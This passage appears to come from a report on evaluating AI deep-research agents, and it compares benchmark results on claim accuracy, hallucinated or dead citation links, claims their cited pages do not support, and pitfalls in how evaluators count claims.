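*MiroEval* checks claims against the web whether or not the report cites a source. An AI agent splits each report into statements, searches for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unverifiable. The table shows totals over 70 tasks for six of the 13 systems, with reports collected in March 2026. Insight is an LLM judge's score out of 100 for the quality of the analysis. The last column is based on the assumption that the published lengths are in characters.

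| System | Mean length | Insight | Right | Wrong | Unverifiable | Right per 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 61,739 | 79.8 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 | 8.6 |
| Gemini | 49,343 | 76.6 | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 11.7 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 20,442 | 80.3 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI | 17,669 | 74.3 | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 27.0 |
| Manus | 10,263 | 54.8 | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 27.4 |
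| Grok | 7,585 | 56.3 | 1,924 | 368 | 699 | 36.2 |

The average Kimi report had 8 or 9 wrong claims and the average Manus report had fewer than 3, but Kimi also made twice as many claims in total. Of Kimi's claims, 10.7% were wrong and 22.6% were unverifiable, compared with 7.3% and 17.5% for Manus.

However, Kimi's insight score was 25 points higher. The developers describe its reports as rich in analysis that verifiable evidence doesn't always support, and suggest that Manus puts factual caution ahead of depth. Kimi's reports were six times as long as Manus's but contained less than twice as many correct claims, so most of the extra length didn't add verified facts. Some of it may be the analysis that earned the high insight score.

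Grok's results show the problem with judging reports by density. Of the 13 systems, Grok had the most correct claims per 10,000 characters, but also the lowest average share of correct claims and an insight score near the bottom.

The developers cite MiroThinker-H1 as a counterexample to the idea that many claims must mean many errors. It made slightly more correct claims than Kimi in a third of the length, and it made the fewest wrong claims of any system, 161. MiroMind, the company behind the benchmark, also makes MiroThinker, and it based some of the tasks on patterns in its own users' requests. But OpenAI's system, which has no such connection, made almost as few wrong claims, 170 out of 4,001.

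Across all 13 systems, the average share of correct claims tends to be lower when systems make more claims (rank correlation −0.37) or write longer reports (−0.40). Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few systems, so the data suggest a modest trade-off between volume and accuracy but don't establish one.

### Links that lead nowhere

A citation can't support a claim if its page doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench. They call a link non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They call a non-resolving link hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has no copy of the page.

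Gemini's deep research product gave 113.1 links per question, more than any other system. Of these, 18.5% (about 21 per report) didn't resolve and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. OpenAI's product gave 41.2 links, of which 10.1% didn't resolve and 3.5% counted as hallucinated. The eight models with ordinary web search gave between 3.0 and 24.3 links, and 5.4% to 8.8% of those links didn't resolve.

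Rao and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the number of citations and their reliability is "if anything, inverse". Their second test, on expert-written questions from 32 fields, partly supports this. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% failed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3 and had the highest failure rate, at 9.4%. In the first test, OpenAI's deep research product had a lower rate of hallucinated links than six of the eight search models, despite giving far more links. How a system produces its links seems to matter more than how many it gives.

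The label "hallucinated" may also be too harsh for some URLs. A real page that disappeared before the archive copied it gets the same label as an invented one. An expired redirect URL would get it too, because the archive is unlikely to hold a copy. If Gemini's reports contained many redirects, part of its 13.3% could be due to link format.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. This brought the share of links that didn't work below 1% for all three models. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

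Evaluators still have to decide how to count pages they can't open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of addresses and left them out. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 15 lead to unreadable pages, and 68 of the other 85 support their claims. Accuracy is 80% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable pages and 68% if the evaluator counts them as failures. Many such pages are real but are behind a paywall or block automated visitors, so it is best to report them separately.

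### Working links and unsupported claims

Most links work, but the linked page often doesn't support the claim beside it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions with three checks: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's specific facts. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims had their facts supported by the page. Including the three open models widened that range to 24% to 77%.

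Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but a claim also fails if the page doesn't mention the fact or the judge is unsure. At a rate of 39%, a reader who clicked on those links would often not find the stated fact, but the other 61% of the claims were not necessarily false.

They also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other actions) a model could make before answering. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

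| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues report a fall of about 42%, which is the average of a fall of 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The rates of working links and relevant topics stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the fall.

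Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which fact came from where. It may instead be that a model makes only a few simple claims with two tool calls and attempts harder ones with 150. The percentages at two calls may also come from very few claims, since 80.0% could be 4 out of 5 and 78.6% could be 11 out of 14.

The number of supported claims can rise even as their share falls. If Claude made 10 cited claims with two tool calls and 60 with 150 calls, its supported claims would rise from 8 to about 35, and its unsupported ones from 2 to about 25. More research could then improve a report's coverage while making any one claim less trustworthy. This may be why systems that read more scored higher in DRACO, where few criteria penalise errors.

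### A longer answer with better support

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they put 303 questions to several AI search products in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode wrote the longest answers, averaging 141.6 statements, and had the best support, with only 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. The four other deep research products averaged 24 to 53 statements, and 53.6% to 97.5% of their relevant statements were unsupported.

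Some of these figures are hard to believe. Gemini's answers averaged only 23.9 statements, although its reports in ResearchRubrics ran to thousands of words. The program that collected the answers may have missed part of the text. Perplexity had the 97.5% rate, yet 58% of its citations were accurate, which suggests that the judge classed most of its supported statements as irrelevant to the question. In a test of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts on support also correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62. GPT-5's lead is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact rates are doubtful.

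The study is more convincing on the length of source lists. You.com's deep research product listed 57.2 sources per answer and never cited 66% of them. GPT-5 listed 18.3 and cited them all. A count of listed sources would have ranked You.com far ahead of GPT-5.

### Where claim counts go wrong

The number of claims depends on how the evaluator splits the text. "The company, founded in Oslo in 2010, employs 400 people" can be one claim or three. If only the number of employees is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 or 2 out of 3. Evaluators also disagree about which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This suits a paragraph that summarises one source, but it marks the system's own remarks as unsupported if they come before the citation.

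The count also depends on how researchers merge statements. Du and colleagues merge them only when they cite the same page, so a fact with links to three pages counts as three effective citations. This rewards a system for finding independent confirmation, but also for linking to three copies of one press release.

Changing the judge can greatly alter the totals. *A Tale of Two Graphs* rescored commercial systems' reports from DeepResearch Bench with a different version of the judge. Gemini's supported citations fell from 111 to 53 per report and its accuracy from 81.4% to 72.1%. The implied total fell from about 137 citations to 74, so the new judge must have found or kept far fewer statements. Perplexity's lead in accuracy shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9. Pages that changed or disappeared in the meantime could explain some of the lower accuracy. Claim counts from two studies are therefore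 hard to compare, and an evaluator should score every report with the same program and judge at about the same time.

A simple count also gives a trivial claim the same weight as a central one. Suppose a 3,000-word report makes 60 claims, of which 40 hold up. Its developer then adds 500 words containing 50 easily confirmed facts, such as founding dates and head office locations. The share of supported claims rises from 67% to 82%, and supported claims per 1,000 words rise from 13 to 26, though the reader has learned nothing useful. Ordinary filler, by contrast, lowers the number of supported claims per 1,000 words. Counting only claims that bear on the needed points, or weighting claims by importance as rubrics do, would fix this, but somebody would have to decide what matters before seeing the reports.

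Errors also differ in importance, but each counts as one wrong claim. In a report on whether to buy a company, a wrong founding date matters little, while a wrong figure for the company's debt could reverse the recommendation.

Analysis is the hardest part to check. If a system works out for itself that a company's advantage will erode because its main supplier has begun to compete with it, no web page is likely to confirm this. A claim checker will probably mark the conclusion unverifiable or unsupported, which may explain some of Kimi's 1,256 unverifiable claims. A system that only copied sentences from its sources would avoid the problem and score very well. To avoid penalising original reasoning, an evaluator can label such conclusions separately and check the facts they rest on, in this case whether the supplier has entered the market and how much the company buys from it. Someone who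 knows the industry would then have to judge whether the conclusion follows from those facts.
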